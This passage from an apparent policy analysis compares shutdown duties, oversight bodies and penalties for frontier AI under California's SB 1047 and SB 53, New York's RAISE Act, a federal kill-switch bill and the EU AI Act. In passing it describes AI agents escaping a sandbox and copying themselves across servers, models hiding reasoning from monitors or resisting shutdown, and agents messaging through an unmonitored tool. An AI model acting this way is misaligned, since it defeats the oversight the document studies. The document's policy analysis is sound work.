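Developers can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have effectively banned publishing the weights of covered models. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and that one complaint was about "technically infeasible requirements".

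The California Legislature's summary of an earlier draft of SB 1047 refers to a full shutdown "of the covered model" and does not limit this to the developer's own copies. Legislators answered the objection by adding that limit to the definition. Under the enrolled text, a company could publish its weights and still comply if it could shut down the copies it controlled.

This was probably the only workable answer, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous copies: stolen ones, ones whose users have removed the safeguards, and any that a model has made of itself on an outside server. To limit the risk from these copies, SB 1047 relied on earlier precautions, such as protecting the weights and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court judging a release could have considered that the developer could not undo it, so offering a model through a website might have been lawful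 while publishing the same model for download was not. Open developers therefore still had some reason to worry after the amendment, even though it removed a duty they could not have met.

### Operators of computing clusters

SB 1047 placed a second shutdown requirement on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. An operator had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. Besides the identity and payment checks in section 22604, the operator had to log the internet addresses from which a customer used the cluster, with dates and times. If a customer repeatedly used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's details again before each use.

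This shutdown power was broader than the developer's because it covered everything the customer was running, including small and harmless models. If a developer ignored the law and refused to stop a dangerous training run, its compute provider could also have stopped it.

However, the bill did not specify when an operator had to use the switch. An operator that installed the switch but declined to use it would apparently have complied with section 22604, leaving the attorney general little basis for suing.

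The size threshold of 10^20 operations per second also left a gap. An Nvidia H100 chip has a theoretical capacity of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would need around 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Running a single stolen copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of that, so thieves could have rented a few servers from a small hosting company that had none of these duties.

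### When the developer would have had to stop

SB 1047 required developers to shut down a dangerous model only indirectly, through their own protocols. A developer's protocol had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown (section 22603(a)(3)(H)), and the developer had to implement it as written. A developer that left the model running once those conditions were met would therefore have broken the law.

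A developer could have written very narrow conditions for a shutdown, such as a confirmed attack with mass casualties. The backstop would then have been the ban on using or offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but that ban exempted training, so the protocol mattered more during training.

The attorney general could not have ordered a shutdown, but section 22606(a)(4) would have let the office ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, but only after seeing evidence. The attorney general might not have heard of the problem until the developer filed an incident report, 72 hours after learning of it. An injunction would have been suitable for reversing a reckless release, but too slow to stop a model that was copying itself from server to server.

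The RAISE Act as passed did not require companies to build a shutdown switch. But its ban on deployments that would create an unreasonable risk covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, so a company that discovered a grave danger would have had to stop running the model. The attorney general could seek an injunction under § 1422. The weakness is that a company without a working switch might not have broken any rule until it needed one.

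### What remains in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

A mid-2025 draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly analysed, reduced the shutdown rule to a disclosure requirement. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the model copies they controlled, but they wouldn't have needed that ability. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), doesn't include this disclosure requirement. It requires a large frontier developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the description doesn't have to mention a shutdown. New York's amended text has the same requirement.

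A company violates both SB 53 and the RAISE Act if its framework promises to take a model offline after a serious loss of control and the company leaves the model running to avoid upsetting customers. The penalty clauses, including § 1427 of the New York State Senate's text, provide only for fines.

The attorneys general could seek an injunction under older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful business practices, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law gives the attorney general a similar remedy against repeated or persistent illegality. A judge might then order a company not to release a model until it had run the tests it promised in its framework. A judge would be much less likely to order a company to withdraw a dangerous model if the company had kept all its promises.

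New York forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement, which lists such things as their addresses, owners and contacts, and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This ban applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, so it would not stop a company with a dangerous model if its statement and payments were up to date.

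### The Lieu–Moran bill

The Hugging Face hack brought the shutdown idea back. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require certain companies to be able to:

- stop a system's inference, meaning its production of outputs
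- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill itself only requires the department to consider mandating throttling, or slowing the system down, as part of a graduated response. That response could also include disabling one capability or moving a customer to an older version. Moving a customer to an older version is a more practical answer to the infrastructure problem than SB 1047's general instruction to consider it.

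The bill would also give the federal government a power that SB 1047 withheld from California's attorney general. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order to a company without going to court first, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

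Lieu's office argues that the government needs a clear procedure because it has already had to improvise. The office says the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities.

Under the federal bill, the department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident" had occurred. The incident need not involve deaths, since interference with a shutdown instruction counts, as does a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But if tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the company released it anyway, the department could not order a shutdown on that ground alone. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue at that point. The federal bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which fits poorly with an emergency power.

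The bill also might not have covered the hack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to third parties. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, but most of them were copies of an unreleased model and would still fall outside the bill.

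The revenue test could delay coverage of new models too. To be covered, a company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a model released in March would be outside the law until at least the following January, however popular it was. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule.

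In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. He will chair the House Democratic caucus by then, which should help. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

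### Proposals in California and New York

Newsom's position has changed since 2024. Jackson notes that the expert report he commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 didn't mention a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). In the order, he asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

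The recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning a model designing its own successor without human input. The cap would restrict work inside companies that SB 53 only requires them to describe.

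The word "verified" goes beyond SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability but did not expressly require anyone to test it. The plan would provide several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). It would also cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, giving officials a better chance of learning about an emergency while it was still happening.

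The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law and decide who can give the order, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

New York is at an earlier stage. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul said on 21 September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch, but it mentions no bill. DIGIT could study the idea and recommend it in an annual report. The office would have trouble imposing a kill switch by regulation, because its rules must implement a statutory article that contains no shutdown duty.

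### If a company won't or can't comply

All these proposals depend on the company cooperating, or at least having a working shutdown switch. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual last resort, cutting off the electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough today. Officials might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, data centres have backup power, which kept some of them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

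The paper finds that a power cut would be most useful in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. If the company won't act, the realistic route is through the courts. The paper also criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. That criticism only partly applies to the Lieu–Moran bill, which requires companies to build the means of stopping a system in advance and officials to check that they have done so. The bill provides no way to stop a copy that the company doesn't control.

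### The Commission's power to restrict or recall

The EU already has the kind of power that Newsom and Lieu propose. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

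Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the definitions roughly indicate what the terms mean for models. Withdrawal aims to stop further supply. Recall aims to return the product to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. For a model that customers use over the internet, the provider can do both by closing access. For a downloadable model, the provider can remove the file from its website and ask people to delete their copies, but the Commission's order can't ensure that those copies are deleted, and SB 1047 couldn't have done so either.

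The procedure isn't designed for a crisis that unfolds within hours. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. This should work reasonably well for a model whose safeguards prove weak. Another limitation is that the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns its supply to the market, so it may not let the Commission halt a training run or shut down a model that only the developer's staff use.

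The Act doesn't expressly require providers of general-purpose models to build a shutdown capability. Article 14 does require that a human overseer be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical care, with a "stop" button or something similar. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also act under Measure 4.2 of its safety chapter if they find that a model's systemic risk is no longer acceptable. They must take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the model, without waiting for the Commission to ask.

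## The public bodies in charge

SB 1047 would have divided oversight among an existing state agency, a new expert board and the attorney general. SB 53 gave oversight to existing bodies. The RAISE Act as passed also created no new regulator, but the amended version created DIGIT, an office inside New York's financial regulator.

| Power | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
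| Make rules | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Cal OES, only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | DIGIT | European Commission |
| Receive incident reports | Attorney general | Cal OES | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Demand documents | Attorney general, for protocols, audit reports and cloud operators' records | No express power | No express power | Commission |
| Test a model | No express power | No express power | No express power | Commission |
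| Charge developers fees | No | No | Department of Financial Services | No |
| Publish findings | No regular report | Yearly reports from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 | Periodic reviews of the Act |
| Penalise without going to court | No | No | DIGIT, for registration and fee violations | Commission |

The attorneys general of both states can also subpoena documents under older laws once they open an investigation. No state text gives anyone the power to routinely enter a laboratory or test a model.

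### SB 1047's board and agency

Section 11547.6 of the Government Code, which the California Legislature's enrolled bill would have added, created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members from 1 January 2026:

- five chosen by the governor and confirmed by the Senate: someone from the open-source community, someone from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
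- two academics with expertise in AI, chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly
- two chosen by the Senate Rules Committee, with no required background

Members could not take instructions from anyone, hold an incompatible job, or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The last rule would have made the industry seat hard to fill. An OpenAI engineer with company shares could not have taken the seat, so the member would probably have come from a firm too small for the bill to cover.

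The independence rules had a large gap. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but only "at the pleasure" of whoever had appointed them, so a governor could have dismissed an appointee over a vote. The governor's five appointees would also have been a majority. The bill set no waiting period before a former member could work for a developer.

The Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, would have drafted regulations updating the compute thresholds and setting requirements for auditors. The board could not have written rules itself, but the agency's regulations would have needed its approval to take effect. The agency would also have had to issue guidance every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on preventing unreasonable risks. This guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developer's duties.

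That guidance would have partly answered the complaint that companies could only learn what "reasonable care" meant by being sued. Developers would have had to consider the guidance but wouldn't have had to follow it. If a company had ignored it, though, a court would have wanted to know why, since weapons and safety experts would have approved it.

The agency would have had trouble learning what to put in the guidance, because incident reports, compliance statements and unredacted protocols would all have gone to the attorney general, and the bill had no procedure for passing them to the agency or the board. The people writing the rules might have known little more than the public about problems inside the companies.

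Earlier drafts had concentrated these jobs in a new Frontier Model Division, at first within the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries, advised the attorney general and charged fees to cover its costs. Wiener removed it in August 2024, after Anthropic requested this in a letter. The enrolled bill kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine, but dropped the fees, so taxpayers would have paid for oversight.

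### An emergency agency as the recipient of AI reports

Under SB 53, Cal OES must set up one channel for reports of critical safety incidents and another for summaries of risk from internal use, according to the official digest in LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. Only the attorney general can sue, according to a section-by-section summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Government Operations Agency keeps one job from SB 1047, hosting the consortium that plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but it has no part in regulating developers.

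Cal OES coordinates the state's response to fires, earthquakes and floods. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions. About $2.4 billion and a third of the positions are for managing grants and disaster funding, and none of the agency's nine divisions is for AI. It is therefore much less equipped for SB 53 than its total budget and staff would suggest.

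There is still a reasonable case for choosing Cal OES. It oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which deals with cyberattacks, and the State Threat Assessment System. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a water plant, the agency already knows whom to call. New York's legislators made a similar choice in June 2025, when they named the state's emergency services division as one of the recipients of incident reports.

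The portal Cal OES built fits this reasoning. The agency lists it under the Cybersecurity Integration Center, and developers use it for both incident reports and summaries of internal use. But the two kinds of document require different skills. An incident report may require a quick phone call to the police or a utility. In a summary of internal use, a developer might report that a model sometimes hides its reasoning from a monitor but scored below the company's danger threshold. The reader then has to judge whether the test was any good, which emergency planners and most cybersecurity analysts don't normally do.

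Cal OES's largest technology project is a discouraging precedent. The agency expected to finish replacing the state's 9-1-1 telephone system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, most of it on monthly running costs, and the expected completion date had slipped to 2030. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's fiscal adviser, complained that Cal OES had not given legislators critical details about its new plan. Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee said earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems.

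Running a telephone network has little in common with reading safety reports, so this is weak evidence about how well the agency will read them. It is more relevant to the reports Cal OES must write. SB 53 relies on a yearly summary from Cal OES to warn legislators about AI incidents, and the agency may legitimately leave a lot out. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars it from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to Johnson, the individual incident reports the agency shares with legislators may also have redactions for trade secrets.

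Cal OES's only rulemaking power under SB 53 is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. Developers can then comply by following the federal standards instead. Cal OES has no general authority to specify what an internal-use summary must contain, so it can't respond to uninformative summaries by issuing a binding template.

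The Department of Technology has an even weaker role, because it can only advise. It normally deals with the state's own computer systems, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand training figures from developers, so it has to rely on published estimates and whatever companies choose to tell it.

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, is the best equipped of the three. In the same budget, it had about $691 million for legal services and 6,093 positions, more than three times as many as Cal OES. Its Division of Public Rights has sections for antitrust, consumer protection and corporate fraud, though the budget agenda lists none for AI. The division's lawyers know how to bring a case against a large company, but they would probably have to hire outside experts to interpret the company's test results.

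### DIGIT's power to make rules

The amended RAISE Act puts one office, DIGIT, in charge of most of this. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, and it reports to the department's head, the superintendent. The department has no history of judging AI models, but its cybersecurity regulation has required financial companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours since 2017, the same period as in the RAISE Act.

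Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's final text lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT could use such rules to define a vague term or explain how to calculate gross revenue. The section also lets DIGIT "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information after a critical safety incident.

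This second part could fix some of the law's weaknesses. The Act makes follow-up reports on incidents optional, but DIGIT could require one that explains the cause. It could perhaps also require developers to report stolen weights when nobody has been hurt. DIGIT can't change the statutory definition of a "critical safety incident" to include these thefts, but the rule could create a separate report for them.

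A developer might challenge such a rule in court because the statute lets DIGIT "consider" additional requirements but never expressly lets it impose them. DIGIT would reply that the power to consider new requirements is pointless if it can never adopt one, which seems the better argument. New York's highest court also limits how far an agency can make policy on matters the legislature has not addressed. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made political choices that belonged to legislators. A rule requiring a report on the cause of an incident would probably survive, since the statute mentions post-incident information. A duty to report harmless thefts would be more vulnerable, because the legislature chose to require an injury.

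The power covers reporting and publication, not the safety of models. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority "broad", which is fair for rulemaking, but the attorney general has most of the enforcement authority.

No proposed RAISE Act regulation appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the law will probably take effect without regulations in place. The department's procedure is slow. According to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026), it posted draft rules for "buy now, pay later" lenders on 23 February and took early comments until 5 March, with another 60 days of public comment to follow formal publication. If DIGIT followed the same steps with a draft posted on 7 December, it could not finish before mid-February. New York agencies can adopt emergency rules faster, but those expire unless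 the agency renews them or completes the normal procedure.

### Registration, fees and daily penalties

Large frontier developers need a current disclosure statement to operate in New York. Section 1428 requires them to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date.

In the statement, a privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only those who own 50% or more. An investor with 12% of a private laboratory would therefore be listed, but could be left out once the laboratory went public.

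The lower burden on public companies makes some sense, because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a public company's shares to identify themselves. For a private laboratory, officials could learn something new from the list, such as whether a foreign government's fund or a rival developer has a large stake. DIGIT must publish the names of the registered developers, but the Act is unclear on whether it must also publish the names of their owners.

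The company must also name three contacts. The main one is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies, but the Act doesn't require anyone to answer. DIGIT may be able to get answers through the statement instead, since it must contain "all the information required by the office", which suggests that DIGIT can add questions to the form. A company that left those questions blank would have an incomplete filing and might lose its right to operate a frontier model in the state.

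Developers pay for the system in "pro rata shares" of the department's costs, including indirect ones. The statute doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the work costs $6 million a year and three developers have group revenues of $1 billion, $9 billion and $50 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each, or 0.2% of the smallest company's revenue. Shares based on revenue would be $100,000, $900,000 and $5 million, or 0.01% of each company's revenue. DIGIT will have to choose a method, and the smaller companies have good reason to argue for shares based on revenue.

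If a developer doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than a tenth of 1% of revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. The fine might be enough to prompt a developer that forgot to file, but the ban on operating without a statement is the more serious threat.

For unpaid fees, DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could simply mean that DIGIT may collect the debt. But the clause lists the amount among civil penalties that apply in addition to any other liability, so a company that owed $2 million might have to pay $4 million. The penalty clause also uses the term "large frontier model", which the Act never defines.

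### New York's preparations

On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as its deputy director. Spangler reports that Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That background suits the work of setting up registration and drafting rules, but it doesn't give the office anyone who can examine a model technically. The law was due to take effect just over three months after the announcement.

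On 10 November, the day DIGIT opened its registration portal, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that they will also work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks.

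The researchers can read the published frameworks, but it is less clear whether DIGIT could show them the confidential summaries. A public university could count as one of the government bodies DIGIT may share them with, but DIGIT must also take reasonable precautions to limit access to authorised personnel. Without the summaries, the centre could compare companies' promises but couldn't help DIGIT with the risks of unreleased models, where officials most need technical advice.

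Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state can act against those that don't, but a spokesperson declined to give Chip Dispatch's source any specifics. A company that is unsure whether it is covered therefore has little guidance beyond the statute.

On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. The unit was still hiring in mid-November.

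In New York, DIGIT will therefore receive the reports and a separate team will be able to sue over them, which depends on DIGIT choosing to share what it receives. California splits these roles between its Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General's office, with tighter limits on sharing.

### The EU AI Office

The EU puts the reports, the technical staff and the enforcement powers in one institution. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. The office is a small fraction of the size of Cal OES, but all of its staff work on AI.

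Only some of the AI Office's staff supervise general-purpose models. Others promote AI research and the use of AI in industry. The Office is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. The Commission wants European AI companies to grow but also has to supervise them, and its leaders have to consider trade and relations with the United States as well as safety.

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers than any state body. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including the model's source code, and to appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of independent experts can also formally alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk (Article 90).

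The Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The AI Office also needs enough people who can understand the source code it has the power to inspect, and it competes for them with companies that pay far more than any government.

### One weakness under four systems

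Suppose that within a year, confidential filings from three companies show that AI agents inside each company have learned to pass each other messages through a shared storage tool that nobody monitors. No one has been hurt.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have held the filings. If the office had alerted the Government Operations Agency, the agency could have added a recommendation on monitoring such tools to its next annual guidance, subject to the board's approval. Companies would have had to consider the recommendation, and a company that did nothing in response would have had a weak defense in court after an accident.

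Under SB 53, Cal OES would have the filings, but someone there would have to notice the pattern. The agency could tell the Governor's office about it only as far as the law's restrictions on internal-use summaries allowed. Its yearly report has to cover incidents, and the pattern isn't one. Legislators would have to learn of the problem and pass a bill to fix it.

DIGIT could describe the pattern in its annual report, which can cover anything relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could also propose a rule requiring every large developer to publish how it monitors communication between agents, but it could not require developers to do the monitoring. In the EU, the Commission could ask each provider for its records, test the models if the answers were inadequate, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk.

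The example supports using specialised bodies only if their staff would spot the problem. A new office with one technical expert and a hundred summaries to read might miss it as easily as Cal OES would.

### Cost, industry influence and drift

A specialised regulator costs money, though perhaps not much for the handful of very large companies the law covers. Even the hypothetical $6 million bill above would be small for them. The burden of complying with an extra regulator may matter more. When the Department of Financial Services introduced a licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying. That licence required far more than a disclosure statement, so the RAISE Act is unlikely to drive developers away by itself. If DIGIT kept adding reports, its requirements would become more like those of the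 licence.

Capture, the risk that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is serious here because few companies have the knowledge DIGIT needs, and those companies are also the most attractive employers for its staff. Industry welcomed the office from the start. In January 2026 the trade group Tech:NYC (2026) called the proposal "forward-thinking" and praised the "clear, consistent framework" it would give businesses. This praise is weak evidence of capture, since companies can have honest reasons to want clear rules. But DIGIT has to approve each company's reporting schedule and asks the same companies to explain their technology, so it will find it easier to be accommodating than strict.

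The fees don't make this much worse, because developers can't withhold them or switch regulators the way a company can switch auditors. SB 1047's ban on financial interests was a more direct safeguard. The RAISE Act has no equivalent for DIGIT's staff, though they must follow New York's general ethics laws, which restrict former officials from appearing before their old agency. California's arrangement is harder to capture in one sense, since Cal OES has little discretion for a company to influence.

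DIGIT's broad remit could also weaken it. The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) describes the governor's plan as one for "a central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". Problems such as children's use of chatbots affect more voters every day than the security of unreleased model weights does, so they may take up most of the office's time. The fees offer some protection, because the department can charge developers only for the cost of administering the RAISE Act.

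Regulation can also drift from its purpose without anyone changing the statute. In California this would happen because the technology changes while the definitions stay the same, as happened when the Hugging Face hack turned out not to be reportable. In New York, DIGIT can update the reports it asks for, but a superintendent chosen by a less interested governor could agree to yearly summaries instead of quarterly ones, repeal earlier rules or leave posts empty. SB 1047's annual deadlines for new regulations would have made neglect easier to see, though the bill set no penalty for missing them.

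Under SB 1047, changes in federal policy could have affected California's rules. The state's guidance and audit rules would have had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on American competitiveness in its mission. California's board could still have rejected drafts it found too weak, but it could not have approved stronger rules that conflicted with the federal guidance.

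## Penalties and who can sue

Under all four texts, the attorney general must sue to fine a developer for breaking the state's safety rules. New York's registration rules are an exception, since they let DIGIT charge $1,000 a day without going to court. SB 1047 tied its largest fines to the cost of the model and allowed them only if there was some harm or an imminent threat. The later laws set flat amounts, mostly for failing to publish, report or tell the truth.

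| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | § 22606 | § 1422 | § 22757.15 | § 1427 |
| Which developers pay | All developers of covered models | Large developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| For what | Violations that cause harm or imminently threaten public safety | Any violation of § 1421 | Missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents, broken frameworks | Same as SB 53 |
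| First violation | 10% of compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Later violations | 30% of compute cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | None in the penalty clause | None in the penalty clause |
| Damages | Yes, including punitive | No | No | No |

### SB 1047's fines for harm

SB 1047's percentage-based penalties were calculated from the market price of the computing power used to train the model. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, they applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

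Under SB 1047, a violation didn't have to cause a critical harm to draw a large fine. Suppose a developer protected its model's weights badly, and a thief used them to steal $5,000 from a shop. The attorney general could have argued that the violation caused a theft. If the model's compute had cost $1 billion, the fine could then have been as high as $100 million. A judge probably wouldn't have gone that far, but unlike the other three texts, SB 1047 didn't tell the court to tie the fine to the severity of the violation.

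A developer that broke the rules without harming or endangering anyone could not have received this fine, but a court could have ordered it to comply and to pay the state's legal costs. Some smaller penalties didn't depend on harm. Retaliating against a whistleblower could have cost up to $10,000 per employee. A computing-cluster operator that failed to check its customers would have faced the same limits as an auditor who broke the rules, with a maximum of $10 million for related violations.

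After a disaster, damages would probably have mattered more than fines. SB 1047 let the attorney general recover monetary damages without a cap, and punitive damages as well if the state proved malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional, but a developer that maliciously caused $400 million in damage could still have owed that amount plus several times as much in punitive damages. The bill didn't specify how the state would pass the money on to the victims.

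SB 1047 would also have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. Section 22606(c) would have voided terms of service that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. If a group of companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged its structure to escape liability, for example by training the model in a subsidiary with no money, a court could have made the whole group pay. Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a company is a large frontier developer, but the law has no special rule for collecting a fine from affiliates.

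### Fines for paperwork

SB 53 is a weaker law than SB 1047 in most respects, so it is easy to miss that it fines some conduct that SB 1047 did not. Section 22757.15, in GovBuddy's copy of the statute, covers four kinds of failure by a large frontier developer:

- not publishing or sending a required document, or producing one that doesn't comply
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
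- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not following its own framework

None of these violations requires harm, although most incidents become reportable only after someone has been hurt. The New York State Senate's amended text lists the same violations. The June 2025 version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also required no harm, and its penalties covered the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky deployments as well as the paperwork requirements.

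In the following cases, the model cost $1 billion in compute and the developer has no earlier violations. Each amount is the most a court could impose for one violation.

| What happens | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety plan appears six months late, and nobody is hurt | No fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| The company skips a test it promised, and nobody is hurt or in imminent danger | No fine | $10 million | $1 million |
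| The company skips the test, and attackers then use the model to kill 200 people | $100 million plus damages, if the violation caused the deaths | $10 million | $1 million |
| The company follows a weak plan and describes it honestly, and the same attack happens | $100 million plus damages, if it was careless and this caused the deaths | $10 million, if its safeguards were inadequate | No fine |

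SB 53 is therefore stricter than SB 1047 in the first two cases and far more lenient in the last two. A judge could impose the full $1 million because of the deaths in the third case, but the deaths don't raise that limit.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give small frontier developers some duties but set no fines for breaching them. A start-up with little revenue must report a fatal loss of control of its model, for instance, but neither law's penalty clause applies if it doesn't. The attorney general would have to use an older law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 for each violation.

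### The EU's percentage of turnover

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what the provider promised under the Code of Practice.

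The Commission imposes the fine itself, after giving the provider a chance to respond. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise it. The same ceiling applies if a provider ignores a request for documents, supplies misleading information or denies the Commission access to a model. SB 53 has no fine for withholding records from an investigator.

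### The largest fine for one violation

The table applies each limit to a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly the annualised figure that The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI at the end of November 2026. The first row for SB 1047 covers a model just above the bill's cost threshold.

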